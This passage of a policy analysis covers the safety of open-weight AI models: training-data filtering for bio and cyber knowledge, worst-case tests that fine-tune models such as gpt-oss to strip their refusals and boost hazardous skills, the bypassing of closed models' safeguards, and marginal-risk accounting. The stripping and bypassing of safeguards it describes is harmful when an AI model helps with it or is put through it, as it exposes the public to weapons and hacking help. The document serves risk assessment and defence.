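The researchers compiled a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on subjects related to biological threats, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller set used for the last stage of training. The milder filter also removed every flagged document from the main set, but in the last stage it used a second program to keep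 flagged documents classified as harmless. Running the second program took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

The researchers tested the models on biology questions related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. The filter also removed many harmless documents, which could have effects that these tests don't detect.

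The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training defences in the comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those defences but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

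A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave models 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and included the relevant summary with each question. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented models from using the supplied text. But no defence they tested worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

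This weakness matters for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model probably adds little, because a person could run the same search. But a person may not know what to search for or how to use what they find. Casper and colleagues (2026) note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

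O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such attack costs about $50.

Good training data may be harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used documents and test questions from a project that cost more than $200,000, and this material covered only fairly harmless subjects. Collecting dangerous material would take more expertise. If data is the main obstacle, filtering protects better against amateurs than against a state or a group with its own specialists. But researchers don't yet know how good the data would have to be.

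### Newer results on filtering

A document about something harmless can contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing to match their largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30, so token filtering held back medical learning far more.

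Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, which is extra training meant to make a finished model forget something. For the largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning.

Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that filtering could make a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. Rathi and Radford tested a similar concern by training their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more everyday questions. The model trained with whole documents removed did worse and refused everyday questions almost as often as medical ones. A model can therefore learn to refuse questions about a subject it hardly knows, but it is less clear whether it would recognise a disguised harmful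 request.

Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with active suppression, adjusting the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing the protection in a model with about 1 billion weights then took 2.09 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens in their smallest model to 20 times as many in their largest, and the models lost little general ability.

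Two million tokens is still only about twenty books of text. When the researchers continued the attack, the suppressed model answered medical questions at least as well as a token-filtered one. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used different models, a different subject and a different measure of recovery.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, studied models that predict the properties of proteins. Such models can help design medicines but potentially also dangerous viruses, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. As the filtered models grew, they improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

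The filtering therefore affected the intended ability, but fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79 of computing. Most of the relevant data is public, so the difficulty of collecting it would not prevent such fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers or governments may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

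In their experiments, a larger model took more resources to restore, so filtering might be a serious obstacle in much larger models. Rathi and Radford, however, found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training. None of the models in these filtering experiments had more than 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

### Open technical problems

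The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering training data and giving auditors full access to the model the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. A 2026 paper by Casper and colleagues in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* sets out 16 open problems in training data, training methods, testing, staged release and tracing models after publication.

Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics, and for behaviour such as insulting people, which doesn't depend on specialist facts. Hacking knowledge is particularly difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The strongest evidence for filtering comes from biology, but the main concern about Kimi K3 was hacking. That model's refusals blocked few or no attacks in government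 tests.

Researchers also don't know when a model can work out something dangerous from harmless text. Filtering has to cover many languages, as well as images and video. A developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

Making defences added after training more durable is another open problem. The institute says fine-tuning can undo current ones in minutes. One proposal is to teach models false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with invented biology and found no clear benefit over filtering alone. In many cases, the filtered models' scores on the biological threat questions rose after this training.

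A developer could also publish only part of a model and run the rest on its own servers. The developer would keep some control, but the user's computer would have to contact the server for every token, which is slow. Attackers might also be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could instead publish an encrypted version of the model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of weights.

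Watermarks in the weights could help investigators identify a model and trace where a copy came from, but they would not stop anyone from using it. The institute compares this kind of tracing to fingerprinting. People can evade it with some effort, but it would still catch some of them.

### Closed models' safeguards also fail

Closed models' safeguards fail too. Rathi and Radford note that people have found ways past the filters on closed models that take few resources, and UK AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. In the counter-terrorism pilot, the two safest models were Anthropic's closed model, Claude, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. An unaltered open-weight model can therefore refuse as reliably as a closed one.

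Open-weight and closed models differ in what the developer can do after a safeguard fails. Someone trying to get past a closed model's safeguards has to send each attempt to the developer, which may notice and respond, so a method that works at first may soon stop working.

Someone with the weights has to remove the safeguards only once. The altered model keeps working, and they can share it with people who would not have known how to remove them.

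However, the developer of a closed model can act only on misuse it notices, and it cannot take back an answer it has already given. It has more chances to step in when misuse requires many requests, as a long cyberattack does, but a single dangerous answer may get through before anyone notices.

Filtering the training data could help here as well, because someone who gets past a model's refusals still cannot extract knowledge the model was never trained on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that closed developers could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users.

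## Testing the worst case before weights are published

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model as it stands, and can also alter it as a misuser might and test the altered version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI wrote that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined misuser could do, because that person would remove the refusals first.

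*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is software for measuring the "safety gap", the difference between how well a model can answer harmful requests before and after a tester removes its safeguards. The Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, cite evidence in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that the gap widens as models get larger. A developer that tests only the released version may therefore underestimate the harmful capabilities of its largest models the most.

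Training a model to stop refusing requests reveals what it can already do. Someone who wants to misuse the model could go further and train it to be better at something harmful. Wallace and colleagues call both kinds of training malicious fine-tuning. A developer can do this training privately before release as a test.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the worst case for gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights on 5 August 2025. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training systems, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built a similar model from scratch.

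The adversary's budget is generous for altering a model of this size, since it is comparable to the computing cost of the original training run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an illustrative $2 an hour.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist data and practice with a web browser, and another at hacking, using exercises from security competitions. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because the model was far from dangerous in that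 area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers mainly compared the two versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they also tested three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

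The expert scores in this table come from the study and the model card.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts (the released model refused and scored about 0%) |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
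| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

The first row shows why the released version is the wrong one to test. Anyone who saw only that version's score would have concluded that the model was no help at all with these questions, but it outscored the experts once it stopped refusing.

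Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the test of practical knowledge and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. On professional-level competition exercises, the model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that the model usually failed less from a lack of security knowledge than because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on these general skills.

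These results describe the models of mid-2025. A year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an attack on a different simulated network, so OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss can't be used to judge the open-weight models that companies publish now.

The study also tested one of OpenAI's safeguards. The company had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology sources. But the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Filtering had worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter matter, and note that comparisons are hard because developers often don't publish how much they removed. A developer that relies on filtering therefore needs to check that its filter worked.

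### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company did not ask them to repeat the experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and expertise.

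The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. For example, the company added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test. These changes made the test harder to pass.

The reviewers had much less influence over what would count as passing. According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for them. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says it changed none of its conclusions, but it removed one reference to an earlier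 draft of the study at OpenAI's request.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. The company also judged that gpt-oss added little to the biological abilities of existing open-weight models, and it gave both findings as reasons to publish the model. Outsiders can see how OpenAI tested the model and roughly how it scored, but not how close its results came to the score that would have stopped the release.

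### Tests of later models

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a narrower test on its open-weight Inkling models in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge of weapons and hacking. The company found no meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. The fine-tuning removed refusals, but the paper does not describe any training to make the models better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI's test included. The Thinking Machines test therefore gives less information about what a well-funded group could achieve by misusing the models.

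Outsiders did the testing of Kimi K3. The British and American tests in July 2026 covered the model as supplied, not a version fine-tuned for hacking. In August, an independent audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), compared Moonshot's own service with the published weights running at another company. Moonshot's service had a filter and let the model reason before answering, while the other company's had neither, so any difference between them could come from the filter, the reasoning or both. Neither this comparison nor the government tests show how much more K3 could do after malicious fine-tuning.

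### What a worst-case test can miss

Tests on altered models come closer to the worst case than tests of the released model, but someone with more money, better data or better software might still get further than the tester did. Tse and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe these tests as giving an upper bound on what misusers could get from the weights.

The result depends first on the adversary the tester assumes. OpenAI assumed one with millions of dollars at most, and a government could easily spend more. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions also excluded a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would intend no harm, but a misuser could start from its version and would need much less money. A tester therefore has to consider the most capable group that might share its work, even if most misusers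 are amateurs.

Wallace and colleagues also lacked examples of previously unknown flaws in real software for the hacking version, though they had plenty of code-breaking exercises. They did not try training the model on the documents that OpenAI's filter had removed, which might have taught it more than reinforcement learning did. Most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for difficult steps in an attack, so the scores are only indirect evidence of what a person could do with the model in a laboratory.

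The software around a model can improve after its release. OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss fairly simple tools, and acknowledge that a system that divides a long job among several copies of a model might do better. People can build such a system years later and use it with the old weights. But more elaborate methods don't always help. Having many copies of the model vote on the answers to biology questions made no difference, and none of the extra methods the researchers tried on hacking added more than four percentage points.

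The researchers estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live network would probably be detected first.

People can also misuse models by combining them. For example, someone might ask a stronger closed model for help with the innocent-looking parts of a plan, and use an altered open-weight model for the parts the closed one refuses. Wallace and colleagues list combining models among the methods that might have raised their scores, but they did not test it. A developer cannot test combinations with models that don't exist yet.

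### How much margin a permanent decision needs

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 60 on some test would be dangerous, and its own model scores 45 after malicious fine-tuning. If better tools add 5 points a year, the model will reach 60 in three years. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test every year and restrict access before that happens. If the weights are public, everyone who kept a copy will have a model that scores 60.

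A developer of an open-weight model would therefore need a rule along these lines:

measured score + what the test missed + later improvement < dangerous score

Nobody knows how large the two middle terms should be. The extra methods added little for gpt-oss in 2025, so the terms were apparently small for that model. But newer models did much better on hacking tasks when the UK AI Security Institute raised its token cap without changing their weights.

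The score that counts as dangerous can change too. Tse and colleagues include a society's ability to withstand attacks in their assessment, so a model that is too risky today might be acceptable once companies have patched their software or DNA suppliers screen their orders better. They recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, but leave the size of the reduction to an overall judgement, which makes it easy for a developer to reach the answer it prefers.

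The developer can partly remedy this by publishing its threshold and margin before it runs the test. METR recommends publishing thresholds in advance, or at least showing them to outside reviewers. Otherwise a developer could see a score of 45 and then decide that a margin of 15 is enough.

If a result is close to the threshold, there is a good case for waiting, because publication is irreversible. But waiting keeps the model from researchers, businesses and defenders who would have used it, and it achieves less if people can already download one that is just as capable.

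### Tying release to test results

Several proposals would have developers release a model in stages instead of deciding once whether to publish its weights. Thinking Machines suggests starting with API access for a limited group, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, the developer could let trusted defenders fine-tune the model on its servers and give vetted safety researchers access to its internals. It could also watch for misuse at each stage and still withdraw access.

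The company admits it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop the process. Without those rules, a developer could go through every stage on schedule regardless of what it found.

Z.ai tried vetted access and a short delay with GLM-5.3, a model it had specifically trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the company would give selected security partners access first and hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source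 projects. It released the weights in late August.

Two weeks could help the maintainers of those projects fix some of the flaws before attackers had the model, but it is very little time for hospitals or factories that update their software slowly. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start, which makes it look more like a head start for defenders than a test that GLM-5.3 could have failed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

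The framework that Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI sorts models into three zones. The developer has to consider versions of a model that other people might make, as well as its own.

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publishes the weights and documentation, and follows the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra protection | Releases in stages, vets users, or offers only an API while it assesses the weights |
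| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

If a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its weights are published, the framework leaves only hosting platforms and other outside defences. Each developer also decides which zone its own model belongs in, so two companies could classify similar models differently.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, call for common standards to prevent that. They note that Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an updated R1 that outscored it on general benchmarks. This doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but it does show that nobody was required to check before the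 weights were published.

They propose that government institutes such as UK AISI develop shared risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was valuable for science, only approved researchers could download it, similar to how researchers must apply to use UK Biobank's medical records. Others could run experiments with it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

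*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by the same three authors, criticises OpenAI's test of gpt-oss as tied to "a moving target" and to the company's internal rules, without outside oversight. The criticism is a little unfair to the reviewers, who improved the test, but it is right about the decision, since OpenAI chose the threshold, kept it private and judged the result.

### Who would control openness

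Shared thresholds would give considerable power to whoever sets them. A main argument for open weights is that they let people outside a few companies and governments study, adapt and benefit from AI. Thinking Machines warns that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few labs. Özcan and colleagues concede that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

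The cost of testing could have a similar effect even if the thresholds were fair. OpenAI could run its own malicious fine-tuning, but it says few others have the means. If every developer had to pass such a test, a university or small company might need help from a larger competitor or a government. Governments could pay for only a limited number of tests. At a million dollars each, ten would use up CAISI's annual budget. Companies that sell access to closed models would also have a commercial interest in strict thresholds, because these would keep rival models from becoming free to download.

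Vetted access raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer that decides who counts as a trusted defender may favour its customers and large, well-known organisations over volunteers who maintain widely used software.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a few people already make these decisions. A company's managers accept a risk on behalf of everyone else when they publish weights, and they decide who may benefit when they keep them private. Tse and colleagues would also limit the strictest testing to models near or beyond the frontier and require much less of the rest, sparing most universities and small developers the expense.

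The rules around the thresholds would largely determine how much power they gave to officials or companies. If the thresholds and test methods were public, a developer could challenge a refusal and outsiders could check whether the testers treated similar models alike. Some biological and cyber tests would have to stay secret, so independent reviewers would need access to them. Requiring withheld models to be retested at fixed intervals would also help, because officials would then have to justify keeping a model closed after defences had improved.

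## Marginal risk: compared with what?

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss partly because it judged that the model added little to the biological abilities of existing open-weight models. That was a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could do without it. A dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if people can already get equally dangerous help elsewhere.

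marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For one kind of misuse, it is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a successful attempt causes. Releasing a model can change all three. It can also help defenders, so the marginal risk may be negative.

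Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so anyone assessing marginal risk has to estimate it. The estimate has to account for search engines, textbooks, closed models whose safeguards people bypass, open-weight models people have already downloaded, and any similar model a rival would have published instead.

### Six steps, applied to hacking

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. The steps cover only deliberate misuse, so accidents need a separate estimate. One of the paper's two worked examples is using AI to search software for flaws that an attacker could exploit.

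| Step | Question | Automated search for software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states, looking for a way into a system |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need only one flaw that works |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Defenders run the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and use several layers of protection |
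| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of an attacker succeeding with one |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders cope with the added risk? | Yes, because models help them find flaws and spot attacks too |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | Defenders losing their better access to the best tools, or a sharp shift in favour of attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They didn't assume that keeping a model closed would stop attackers from using it to find security flaws. Security staff also search for flaws so they can fix them, and a company monitoring its API can't easily tell their requests from an attacker's.

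Applying the same steps in late 2026 gives a less reassuring answer. Open-weight models can now do much more than find flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed whole attacks on simulated networks and refused none of the tasks. The assumption about defenders' access also looks weaker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed ones, so their advantage lasts only as long as the gap. But simulated attacks measure what a model can do, not how many extra real attacks would follow from publishing the weights, which is the question in the fourth step.

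Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose a considerable marginal risk when used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older software to make more than 100,000 of women. Open image generators made the problem worse because someone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, then share it with people who have no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread isn't realistic. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was more practical to target the distribution of the images and of models tuned to make them.

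They also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk. For example, a language model can give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but that information is also available on the internet. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls one MIT study a cautionary tale because it didn't compare open models with closed ones or with web search.

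### How the baseline decides the answer

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 novices a year attempt some harmful task. With web search alone, 1% succeed. With the best existing open-weight model, 3% succeed, and with a new one, 4% would.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Success rate with it | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | 4% | 3 points, or 30 more successes a year |
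| Existing open-weight models | 3% | 4% | 1 point, or 10 more successes a year |

Both answers are correct. The three points measure how much open-weight models have changed the danger, which a government may want to know. If a developer wants to know what cancelling its release would prevent, the answer is one point, assuming that nobody else is about to publish a similar model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these a "pre-AI" and a "post-AI" baseline, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers compare their models with human performance instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without any language models, estimated from past incidents and expert opinion. OpenAI used a post-AI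 baseline for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that the company relied on this comparison more than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

When a closed model is the baseline, the relevant measure is how much help people can actually get from it. Suppose a closed model could raise the novices' success rate to 6% with its safeguards off, but only to 2% with them on. The relevant figure for judging a new open-weight model is then 2%, because the safeguards keep the novices from getting the extra help. If its developer used 6% instead, the release would seem to add no risk. The 6% figure would be a fair baseline if the novices could easily get round the safeguards.

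The number of people who try also matters, not just the success rate. A free model that is easy to use might lead 1,500 people to try instead of 1,000. At a 4% success rate, 60 of them would succeed, so the release would add 30 successes even against the post-AI baseline of 30.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If novices' success rate at a task goes from 3% to 4%, that is an increase of a third, which might be trivial or terrible depending on the task.

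### Ten small increases

Suppose that nine more models follow, and each raises the success rate by another point. The first of the ten releases takes it from 3% to 4%, and the last takes it from 12% to 13%. Every developer can truthfully report that its model added one point, but together the models have added ten points, or 100 more successes a year among the same 1,000 novices. The relative increase shrinks from 33% for the first release to 8% for the last.

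The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in risk, each seemingly acceptable, can add up to a large one. They add up here because each model is more helpful than the one before. If ten models each raised novices' success rate from 3% to 4%, the total increase would be only one percentage point, because a novice needs only one of them.

Developers can reply that comparing a new model with existing ones correctly measures the effect of their decision. Cancelling the tenth release would prevent 10 successes a year. A comparison with web search would attribute 120 to the tenth model, though most of them would happen anyway. This is a good reply for a single developer, but a government making a rule for all ten releases is choosing between a success rate of 3% and one of 13%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts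 that comparing a new model with other models can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" to let open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones.

A developer may also argue, sometimes correctly, that a rival will publish a similar model anyway. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. But suppose two companies are each about to publish a model that would take novices from 3% to 4%. Each assumes the other will go ahead and so calculates that its own release adds nothing. Both publish, and the rate rises by a point that neither counted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

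*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, adds that when a company copies its rivals' lower standards, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and that companies should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks. Coordination would also change the calculation, because if both companies in the example agreed to wait, the rate would stay at 3%.

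Better defences could offset some of the increase, but a developer can't count an improvement that nobody has measured, and models may improve faster than defences.

One way to deal with accumulating risk is to report both baselines and set a limit on the total. With a limit of five points above web search, the first three of the ten releases would be acceptable and the fourth would not. The fourth developer could fairly object that its model added no more than the others. The limit would also encourage companies to publish first, but it would stop the total from rising unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their thresholds.

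### The NTIA report

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is the main example of the US government using marginal risk to decide its policy on open weights. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Secretary to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to report on their risks, benefits and possible regulation. NTIA ran the consultation, received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024.

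NTIA counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones.
- It had to be greater than for other technology, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion weights.
- If the government was considering restrictions on weights, it had to come from future models, over and above what people could already download.

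NTIA included the last condition because a restriction can do little about weights that are already public. The condition makes sense for deciding whether to restrict a model, but it also raises the baseline after every release, so it can hide growth in total risk. NTIA partly guarded against this by warning that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

| Area | Risks NTIA considered | Benefits NTIA considered |
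|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Better cyber defence, more safety research, and audits by outsiders |
| Geopolitics | Rival states using American models for military work and avoiding the effect of US chip controls | Closer ties with allies, and more American influence over AI standards |
| Society | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent | Wider access to what AI can do |

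NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, was more help in making weapons than the information already on the internet. It added that making a weapon also takes expertise and laboratory equipment, which may be a greater obstacle than finding information. The finding about models soon needed updating, because by August 2025 OpenAI was treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

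NTIA had clearer evidence of harm from sexual images, which people were already making with open models. But the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024 came from a closed model.

NTIA's geopolitical analysis is also out of date. In 2024, many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and NTIA worried that foreign rivals would build on them. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so an American restriction would have much less effect on what those rivals can use.

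NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models, but did not rule out restrictions in future either. It recommended a plan with three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government would support research, encourage standards, require audits if appropriate, and maintain a set of risk indicators and thresholds.
2. **Evaluate the evidence.** Officials would measure how long open models take to match closed ones, decide what level of risk might call for action, and keep enough experts in government to judge.
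3. **Act if necessary.** The government could restrict access to models or reduce the risk in other ways.

NTIA recognised that the evidence for restricting a model may appear only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already available. Its partial answer was to watch the leading closed models, since open ones would probably have similar abilities months or years later.

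President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan supported open-weight models that July. The government doesn't appear to have set up the monitoring programme as NTIA designed it, but CAISI provides part of the evidence NTIA wanted by testing open-weight models and comparing them with closed ones. CAISI cannot stop a release, so the government is collecting and evaluating some evidence without a settled way of acting on it.

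### Adding the benefits

Whether a release is worthwhile depends on how the harm it adds compares with the good it does. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps don't include this comparison or what people lose if a developer keeps a model closed.

**Competition.** NTIA argues that open weights reduce a few large developers' control over the AI market. A small company can build a product on a published model without paying to train its own. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing today's leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. But Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights increase competition much among chip makers, and they found that researchers had hardly measured the economic benefits.

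Kapoor and colleagues argue that some research is impossible through an API. For example, researchers who simulate how people behave online need a model that will produce insults, which most closed services would block. NTIA credits Llama 2 with helping researchers study training from human feedback, a method developed at companies that keep their best weights private.

Tse and colleagues count privacy among the benefits of open-weight models, and add that these models can run where the internet connection is unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may discuss, whereas people who have a model's weights can decide this for themselves.

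All these groups argue that open weights make power less concentrated by giving more people a say in how AI develops. Some of them have an interest in openness. Tse's co-authors include staff of Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, and Kapoor's include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host them. Closed developers have the opposite interest, so it is better to judge the arguments on their merits. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for openness but concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise identical closed one.

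Some benefits of open models also have downsides. For example, Kapoor and colleagues say that because people can adapt open models differently, these models could make society less dependent on a few systems that all fail in the same way. But Tse and colleagues point out that if many products use the same few open models, they will share any faults.

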